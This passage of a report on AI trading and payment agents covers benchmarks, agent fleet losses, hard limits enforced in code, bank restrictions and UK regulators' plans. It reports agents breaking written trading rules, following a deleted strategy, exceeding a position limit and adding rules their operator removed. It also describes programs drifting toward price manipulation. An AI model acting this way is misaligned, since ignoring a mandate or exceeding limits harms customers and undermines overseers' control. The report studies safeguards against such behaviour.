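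*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules more directly. It gave five language models strict trading rules as instructions for 30 days of paper trading, while a separate program checked the models' actions. GPT-5.4 earned 5.7 percent but had a pass rate of only 0.682 on the strict rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 earned almost the same, 5.8 percent, but scored 0.847 on a combined measure of rule-following, compared with 0.634 for GPT-5.4. Returns alone would not have revealed this difference. Newer models may follow written rules better, but a gate could have blocked the forbidden trades whichever model proposed them.

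Deleting an instruction may not stop an agent from following it. One DXAP agent held 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its settings, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. A gate that checked each order against the current mandate could have blocked those trades.

### Leverage and liquidations

DXAP's agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. A trader can hold a position several times larger than the money behind it, a practice known as leverage:

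share of the money lost = leverage × fall in price

At 5 times leverage, a 20 percent fall loses everything. The exchange closes the position shortly before that point, which traders call a **liquidation**.

Each step up on the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, so the highest setting was associated with about 1.7 more than the lowest. Market volatility made almost no difference to leverage. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by market volatility, and the median leverage was 5 in every group, although the most volatile markets were 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest. The median position lost about 0.1 percent in the calmest group and almost 1 percent in the most volatile.

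Barton and colleagues conclude that the system around the model, including its settings, determines behaviour more than anything in the users' instructions. But when users named a leverage in their instructions, the agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84, which fits this conclusion poorly. The slider settings also weren't assigned at random, and users who like risk probably choose high settings and write bold instructions too, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

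Liquidations were concentrated in one configuration. Of the 6,400 positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74 percent of the gross loss. Barton and colleagues traced 128 of the liquidations, or 62 percent, to agents that used a momentum strategy, which buys whatever has been rising, and had the trading-frequency slider set to 5. These agents held about 11 percent of the positions. Roughly 18 percent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 percent of the others. Momentum agents with the slider below 5 held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

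The gap is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the slider caused the liquidations, because the users who chose that combination may have differed in other ways. A gate could still use the pattern by setting a lower leverage cap for that one configuration. The cap would have left about 89 percent of positions unaffected while covering most of the liquidations, though it's unknown how many it would have prevented.

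To make the agents more careful, the team also used the prompt to require them to calculate and state, before opening a position, how far the price could move without triggering liquidation. The agents did this for only 45 percent of new positions, and they chose the same sizes either way. Positions with the statement ended in liquidation 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent without it. The statement probably did no harm, and Barton and colleagues think it was a sign of trades that were already aggressive. But it did not restrain the agents, whereas code could calculate the same distance and refuse any order that left too little room.

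### The one causal result

The findings on leverage and liquidations are correlations. Barton and colleagues identify only one clean causal result in the live record, which concerns what the agents saw.

DXAP showed each agent a short list of the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. The third- and fourth-largest risers are usually much alike, but only the third was on the list. Agents picked the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth (uncertainty interval 1.49 to 2.06). This method, called a **regression discontinuity**, compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cut-off. Little else differs between them, so being on the list is the likely cause of the difference.

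A designer can therefore steer an agent by changing what it sees, without forbidding anything. But this steers the agent only loosely, since more than half of all new positions were in assets not on the list. Terminal Pro's software, by contrast, rejected any token that was not on its permitted list. The result also covers only which assets the agents chose, and does not show that a different list would have made them money.

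### What the fleets lost

Only 16.2 percent of Terminal Pro's vaults finished in profit, and the median return was 0.492 times the deposit. Users as a group did better, withdrawing 92 percent of the ether they had deposited, possibly because a few large vaults did well or left much of their ether unspent. Fees explain part of the loss, since the agents traded about $20 million in total and paid 2.3 percent per trade, or roughly $460,000.

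DXAP's agents lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, nearly all of it on paper accounts. They would have lost $148,000 even without fees. On 12 July, no user was in profit. In a later comparison, the agents made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, compared with 50 percent for human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may leave out some of the worst traders. But the paper accounts left out the cost of moving the price and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, which makes the agents' results look better.

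A better model might not have helped much. The team replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in decision quality, though the situations came from only seven days.

A simple rule attached to each order looked more promising. Barton and colleagues calculated that a stop-loss at 2 percent and a profit target at 4 percent would have improved the average return by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly because the stop-loss would have prevented liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable. In practice, positions could also end up without this protection. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective order because the software had hit a quota.

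### Five hard limits for prediction markets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, moved more of the decision out of the language model. Their Raven-Agent trades on a prediction market, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. The model estimates the probability of the event. Ordinary code then decides whether to buy and how much to spend, subject to five hard limits:

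1. a cap on the size of each trade
2. a cap on the total value of open positions
3. a cap on all contracts that depend on the same event
4. a stop-loss that closes a position once it has lost a set share of its cost
5. a halt on new positions once the account has fallen by a set percentage from its peak.

The third limit covers a risk that a cap on each trade misses. Someone who bets on oil reaching $100, $105 and $110 has made three trades, but all three will probably fail together.

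The code chooses the stake with a cautious version of the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet that maximises long-run growth when the true probability is known:

stake = ¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W

Here p is the model's probability that the contract will pay, q is its price and W is the money available. In one recorded case, the model gave an 82 percent chance that oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month, and the contract cost 34.6 cents. With $10,000 available, the formula gives a stake of $1,812. Because p comes from the model, overconfidence raises the stake, so it matters that the caps don't depend on p. The invoice gate would have the same weakness if it took the order value from the proposer.

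Wang and colleagues tested the design by replaying decisions from a live account. Every policy in the comparison used the same forecasts and prices.

| How forecasts became trades | Trades | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that looked profitable | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| The same trades, with more money on larger apparent advantages | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
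| $10 only where the advantage exceeded 5 percentage points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that passed Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| The same 42 trades, with Raven-Agent's stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The best comparison for judging the checks is between the first and fourth rows, whose intervals overlap almost completely. The checks also rejected forecasts for reasons other than the five limits, such as old data or low confidence, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the limits. The stop-loss could not trigger because the replay held every position until the event was decided or the evaluation ended.

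The gain in the last row depends on how the code divided the money among the same 42 trades. Its interval is probably too narrow because it treats the trades as independent. Barton and colleagues found that such intervals were about 2.5 times too narrow in their own data, since positions opened on the same day face the same market conditions. If that factor applied here, the interval would include a loss.

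This replay therefore gives no usable estimate of what the five limits are worth. A survey by Xia and colleagues found that designers of trading agents often specify risk controls but rarely test them in isolation.

### Losses within the limits

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from AllPath, is the clearest case of agents losing money under a working cap. It gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, for 57 days. Code limited spending in any one market to 15 percent of the account and refused any trade the account could not pay for. All six models still lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent.

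A 15 percent cap on each position still allows large losses. Six positions at the cap put 90 percent of an account at risk, and a model can keep making bad bets. One account fell 9 percent in a single session when several related positions failed together. The same six models lost an average of 1.1 percent in four weeks on another prediction market, Polymarket, under the same cap. Their losses therefore depended heavily on what they traded, which the cap did not control.

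Wang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that models frequently ignore risk guidance in their prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe giving the models such guidance but do not count how often the models ignored it. The LiveMACE results are better evidence for that claim.

Hygentra's agents show how an agent can obey its loss limits and still lose. Naja and colleagues found that 97.5 percent of the money lost, before fees, fell within the stop-losses set when the positions opened. This was true even though one of the four agents was unprofitable. That agent gained 1.14 percent on an average winning trade and lost 0.92 percent on an average losing one, so the share of trades it had to win to break even was:

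0.92 / (1.14 + 0.92) = 44.7 percent

The agent won 42.5 percent of its 1,507 trades. Stop-losses kept each loss small, but there were too many losses. The limit on open positions was less reliable. In one of 24 runs, an agent held more than the permitted five positions, which should be impossible if a gate checks every order.

| System | Money | What the limits or settings governed | What still went wrong |
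|---|---|---|---|
| AllPath | Paper | Order size, trades per day, which fields the agent could edit | Stop-losses were not running; the operator later removed 11 of the agent's 19 new rules |
| DX Terminal Pro | Real | Trade size, price slippage, choice of tokens | Only 16.2% of vaults made a profit |
| DXAP | Mostly paper | Leverage rose with the risk slider | One configuration had 62% of liquidations |
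| Hygentra | 18% of trades real | The size of most losses | One agent lost money; stop-losses were off for 13 days |
| Prediction Arena | Real | Spending per market, no borrowing | All six accounts on Kalshi lost at least 16% |

Enforced limits restricted things such as the size of a trade and which tokens an agent could trade, but not whether a trade was worth making. They also applied to each account separately. On the third day of Terminal Pro, 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. Each vault could stay within its own cap while the agents together drove up the volume and momentum that attracted more buyers.

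A limit on total losses would have helped more than a cap on each trade. If Prediction Arena had used Raven-Agent's fifth limit, set at a 10 percent fall from the peak, all six accounts would have stopped opening positions before the end. The account that fell 9 percent in one session had earlier reached $11,554, so the halt would have come at about $10,400, before that session began. Its open positions could still have lost money, and a halt will sometimes stop an agent that would have recovered. But with the account still above its original $10,000, a person would have had to decide whether the agent should keep trading.

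## What banks, payment firms and regulators allow

Few financial firms have had to decide whether a profitable agent should keep trading, because few let agents trade. In 2026 their agents mostly looked things up, drafted replies and recommended actions. Many firms also let agents carry out routine actions under fixed rules, but these rarely included payments or trades. Four of the best-known American firms refused to let their customers' own agents move money. Fear of errors explains part of this caution. Unsettled liability explains more, and the value of cheap deposits probably does too.

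### How much firms delegate

The broadest figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The Centre surveyed 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions, but only 352 were financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions), and the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 81 percent were adopting AI at some level and 52 percent were adopting agents, in line with the "more than half" that Mills gives. That 52 percent includes the 29 percent that were only piloting agents, so fewer than a quarter of the firms had gone further. The Centre also appears to count every firm equally, regardless of size.

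The Bank of England and the FCA asked UK firms more precisely what agents may do in a survey published on 26 October, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report several kinds of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

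| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9 percent of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the following year, so the rule-bound agents in the second row must mostly be used for other tasks.

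Another survey seems to contradict this one. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, a June report by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58 percent of all the firms, compared with 2 percent in the UK survey. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. An agent that pays every invoice within its policy is autonomous in that nobody approves each payment, but in the UK survey it could fall under acting within predefined rules.

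The UK categories also leave out who holds the credentials. Two firms could both truthfully report an agent that acts within predefined rules, even if one has a gate that checks every action against those rules and the other gives its agent the bank login and writes the rules in a prompt.

### Policies without monitoring

Nearly all the firms in the full UK survey (94 percent) had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring. More than four in ten therefore had a policy but no ongoing monitoring. Having a limit is not enough if it isn't enforced. Knight Capital had a position limit, but found that it was not connected to its order router.

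Firms also depend on systems they cannot fully inspect. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. Such a firm may not know when its supplier has changed the model, which weakens the evidence from any earlier trial.

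None of these figures measures how often agents make mistakes. If nine of the 105 firms let agents make payments and all nine went a year without a serious loss, that record would still be consistent with a yearly chance of a serious loss as high as 28 percent per firm, by the same arithmetic as for the invoice agent's trial. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the research firm Gartner expects companies to drop more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value, so cancellations don't measure how often agents make mistakes either.

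### What customers would accept

*AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a page on the FCA's website, describes a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers of financial services that the FCA commissioned for the review. One in five adults was open to AI making decisions for them. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of only about one percentage point, so the question's wording matters more than the sample.

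Being open to an AI "making decisions" is weaker than planning to use one, and the phrase doesn't specify who executes the decisions. A saver might be glad to have an AI choose a pension fund but still want to make the transfer personally, which would limit the agent to proposing. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that US consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase.

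Mills found the strongest demand for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices feel complex or the stakes are high. These are awkward areas to start with because a poor choice of pension fund may take twenty years to show, whereas an agent's mistake in overpaying for trainers is visible within the hour. Around 26 percent of people also trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

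Refusing to delegate can also cost savers money. Only 9 percent of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying 3 percentage points more, savers would gain £9 billion a year, much of it from the banks' income.

### Four American firms turn outside agents away

Meta released a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and some customers tried to have it log in to their financial accounts. Within one week in October, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said outside agents could not move customers' money, PYMNTS reported. Most details about the three banks come from Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Those about Schwab come from a Chinese report, 金融界's *划清界限* (2026).

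| Firm | What outside agents may not do | What the firm still allows | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Log in to accounts or carry out transactions | Read-only access through certain open banking providers | Protecting accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Move money out of accounts | Reading balances through authorised connections | Nobody has settled who is liable |
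| JPMorganChase | Operate inside the bank's systems | Reading balances through authorised connections | "Rogue agents" that could number in the thousands |
| Charles Schwab | Log in as the customer or move funds | Reading balances and research through Schwab's own connection | Unclear liability, and no control over the agent |

Some of these positions are provisional. Bank of America will keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and JPMorgan is building its own protective tools. Several of Canada's biggest banks have also banned AI agents, according to Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow*.

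Sharing a password is one of the worst ways to delegate to an agent, because it gives the agent every power the customer has, including the power to change the address or add a payee. The bank sees an ordinary login, so it can't check the agent's actions against a mandate and may not even know that an agent is there.

Schwab is testing a way to separate deciding from executing. In a pilot described in EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), traders can connect one AI model to Schwab's systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. Schwab still controls authentication. The model can look up a balance and suggest a transfer, but it can't move client funds, so the customer has to make the transfer.

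Read-only access prevents an agent from stealing money directly, but the agent can still leak a customer's balances or talk the customer into a bad transfer.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking dozens of attempts by agents to access customer accounts each week and that the total had not reached hundreds. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026) reports that Wurster saw this as a sign that people were not yet ready to trust AI with their finances. That may be true, but the count includes only the attempts Schwab detected, so it leaves out any agents the firm mistook for customers.

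### Safety or cheap deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from deposits. The average American checking account pays 0.1 percent interest. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10.

Albu cites the same economist's estimate of what this could cost the banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. The banks themselves have raised the possible loss of deposits with regulators.

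The restrictions announced so far are consistent with both motives. JPMorgan's work on its own cash-sweeping product, Smart Cash, doesn't show which motive is at work either, because a bank can supervise its own software more closely than another company's and can also design it to keep the money in the bank.

A transfer to the customer's own savings account at another bank would be a better test. The risk of theft is low if the receiving bank has confirmed that the account belongs to the same person, but the first bank loses the deposit. A payment to an unfamiliar shop carries more risk of fraud and usually takes much less money out of the account. If banks eventually let agents pay shops but not move savings, concern about losing deposits will be a more likely explanation than concern about fraud.

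Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the bans, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers can authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### How banks supervise their own agents

Banks let their own agents do more, though mostly in the back office. BNY, an American bank that holds and transfers assets for investors, uses an agent to answer clients' emails about unsettled transfers. The agent looks up the transfer and drafts a reply, which a manager checks before the bank sends it. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) takes this account from a case study by Microsoft, which sells AI software, and reports that BNY's open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80 percent.

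This figure measures a backlog, and a backlog depends on two things:

open investigations = new investigations per day × average days to close one

Suppose 100 investigations begin each day and each takes five days to close. The bank then has 500 open at any time. If agents cut the average to one day, 100 remain open, a fall of 80 percent. But the backlog would shrink as much if staff closed cases before solving them, or if fewer transfers went wrong. To tell these causes apart, the bank could count how many clients write again about a closed case.

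People tend to do approvals like the manager's review poorly when there are many similar items. A missed error here usually does little harm, because the bank can correct a wrong email with a second one. Drafting replies is therefore a sensible early job for an agent, but doing it well is little evidence of how the same agent would handle payments.

The same PYMNTS article says that DBS, a bank in Singapore, has turned the know-how of its best bankers into software, and that neither bank gives its agents complete freedom. Written expert knowledge could help a gate as much as an agent. If the manufacturer had written down that its purchasing manager always waits for the warehouse to inspect a delivery, the gate could have held the payment for the leaking valves.

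Trading desks are stricter. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report cited by 凤凰网. Schwab's assistant, Charley, will at first handle only information and administrative tasks. Wurster expects AI to help customers research shares and prepare trades, but considers it too risky to let AI make financial decisions without human approval.

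### Who pays for a wrong payment

The banks repeatedly mentioned liability in their explanations, and respondents to the Cambridge survey disagreed about who should be accountable when AI is involved. Regulators most often put primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution (38 percent), but only 18 percent of financial firms and 16 percent of AI vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case.

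A case-by-case approach sounds flexible, but it leaves a bank unable to predict what an agent's mistake will cost. The bank's expected cost per payment is:

error rate × average loss × chance that the bank has to pay

Suppose an outside agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and the average wrong payment loses $500, for an expected loss of 50 cents per payment. If nobody knows who is liable, the bank might guess that it would have to cover the loss half of the time, at an expected cost of 25 cents per payment. If it makes the customer confirm every payment, it can argue that the customer agreed, and its chance of having to cover the loss might fall to 10 percent, or 5 cents per payment.

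The table shows who bears the loss, using two catch rates from the studies of human approvers, 14 and 60 percent.

| Arrangement | Total expected loss per payment | Bank's share | Customer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation, liability uncertain | 50 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Confirmation that catches 14% of errors | 43 cents | 4 cents | 39 cents |
| Confirmation that catches 60% of errors | 20 cents | 2 cents | 18 cents |

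The bank gains from confirmation in both cases. Ignoring the time it takes, the customer gains only if confirmation catches more than about 44 percent of errors. Below that rate, confirmation mainly moves the loss from the bank to the customer. The figures are invented, but when liability is unclear, a bank does have a reason to ask for confirmation even if it prevents few mistakes.

Customers can reasonably object to a rule that treats every tap on a screen as full consent, because they see less information than the bank does and may be approving their thirtieth request of the day. But if a bank had to refund every error made by software it neither chose nor controls, its easiest response would be to keep blocking that software.

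A better rule would place each loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. The bank would pay if it executed a payment outside the customer's signed mandate. The agent's developer would pay if the agent stayed within the mandate but ignored what the customer had asked for, for example by buying the wrong size of shoe. The customer would pay if they signed a clearly stated mandate for the wrong thing. AP2's signed mandates and receipts could provide much of the evidence needed to apply this rule, though they do not allocate losses. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS, so a private agreement may come before a law.

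### What the FCA is planning

The UK's Senior Managers Regime already makes named executives personally accountable for their areas of a financial firm. No firm that contributed to the Mills Review argued for changing this model. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA repeated in November that obligations stay with a business and its senior managers when the business uses agents.

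That covers a bank's own agent, but not a general-purpose assistant from a technology company that may not be a regulated financial firm. So the first of Mills's seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that don't. Three more apply directly to delegation: the FCA should monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its frameworks, enable the foundations for agentic finance, and build its own AI tools to supervise a market full of agents. The rest concern coordination between regulators, a larger AI Lab, and a public-interest service to help people with their finances.

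Mills does not expect full autonomy in most of finance, and thinks it would be a poor fit for both the current rules and what the British public would accept. The recommendations do not bind the FCA, whose board and executives decide which to adopt.

The regulator began to act on some of them in October. Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, spoke for it in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The FCA plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). These subjects correspond closely to the parts of a separated design. Before a bank can act on an agent's proposal, it needs to know which agent made it and what that agent's mandate is. Someone then has to execute the action, and someone has to be accountable for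 it. The FCA also intends to automate more of its supervision so that it can intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change.

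The second group is harder to supervise. An assistant that compares savings accounts in March may be able to open one by June after a software update, and it may look the same to the customer. A developer that separates proposing from executing would at least have a clear point to ask about authorisation, when it first gives the executor a credential that can move money.

The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, and has given firms examples of good and poor practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). A limit protects the customer only if something outside the language model enforces it, and nothing outside the model enforced the sliders in DX Terminal Pro.

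### Trials under a regulator's eye

The FCA's AI Lab offers a sandbox for firms that are still experimenting and AI Live Testing for those ready to release an application into UK markets, according to The Star. The Star credits this approach with helping British banks move ahead of European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing tasks. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act has left firms uncertain about how the law will treat agents in finance. *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (Rusu, 2026) announced in April that the Lab would expand its practical support.

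Taking part in such a programme should not count as a safety certificate. Firms that volunteer for a regulator's scrutiny are probably more careful than average and may well bring their best-prepared product. To learn from the results, other firms would need to know how many actions the agent proposed, how many the gate refused, how many errors staff found afterwards and how long it took to find them.

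Pooling these results across firms would be especially useful. If ten firms with similar agents and tasks each had 300 payments without an error, their combined results could lower the upper bound on the error rate from about 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The gain would be much smaller if all ten used the same model, because a weakness in that model could affect them all.

### When many agents act at once

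Every control described so far applies to a single firm or customer, but central banks worry about what firms and customers do collectively. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, examined what could happen if many agents respond to similar information. Their combined actions could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

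Suppose forty asset managers each have an agent that may sell up to £50 million of government bonds a day without approval. If all forty react to the same news by selling the full amount, they sell £2 billion in a few minutes. Each gate correctly allows its agent's sale because the sale is within the limit. The rush into a single token in DX Terminal Pro was a small-scale version of this.

Savings could move in the same way. Mills suggests that agents might shift money continuously, each seeking the best deal for its own customer. If agents controlled £20 billion of a bank's £100 billion in deposits and all moved it to a rival offering slightly more interest, the bank would lose a fifth of its deposits in a day. No agent would have made a mistake, and each customer would be better off. But the bank would have lent much of that money out for years and couldn't call it back in time.

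In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive said in June that the regulator was putting more emphasis on such system-wide risks (Rathi, 2026). The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the Bank of England has referred to a possible regulatory framework designed for autonomous agents, and to the need for kill switches to protect markets from system-wide harm.

A market-wide kill switch is harder to build than a circuit breaker for one agent because the agents must first be identified, and an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. Reliable agent identity, the first item in the FCA's framework, is therefore needed both for the switch and for settling disputes.

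Stopping every agent could also make a crisis worse, because some will be buying in a falling market and others will be trying to close losing positions. A market-wide switch might therefore need an exception for closing orders, like the one in AllPath's code. Agents could then reduce existing positions but not open new ones, though a wave of closing orders is often the problem in a panic.

Some harm would never trigger a switch. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that did not communicate still drifted towards manipulating prices by responding repeatedly to one another's trades. Prices in such a market could look calm, and a supervisor would have to compare several firms' trading to notice the manipulation. This is a stronger argument for the FCA's own AI tools than for a switch.

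The Bank would also have to decide who may use the switch. Anyone who gained control of it could halt agents' payments across the country, so its credentials would need at least as much protection as any the agents use.
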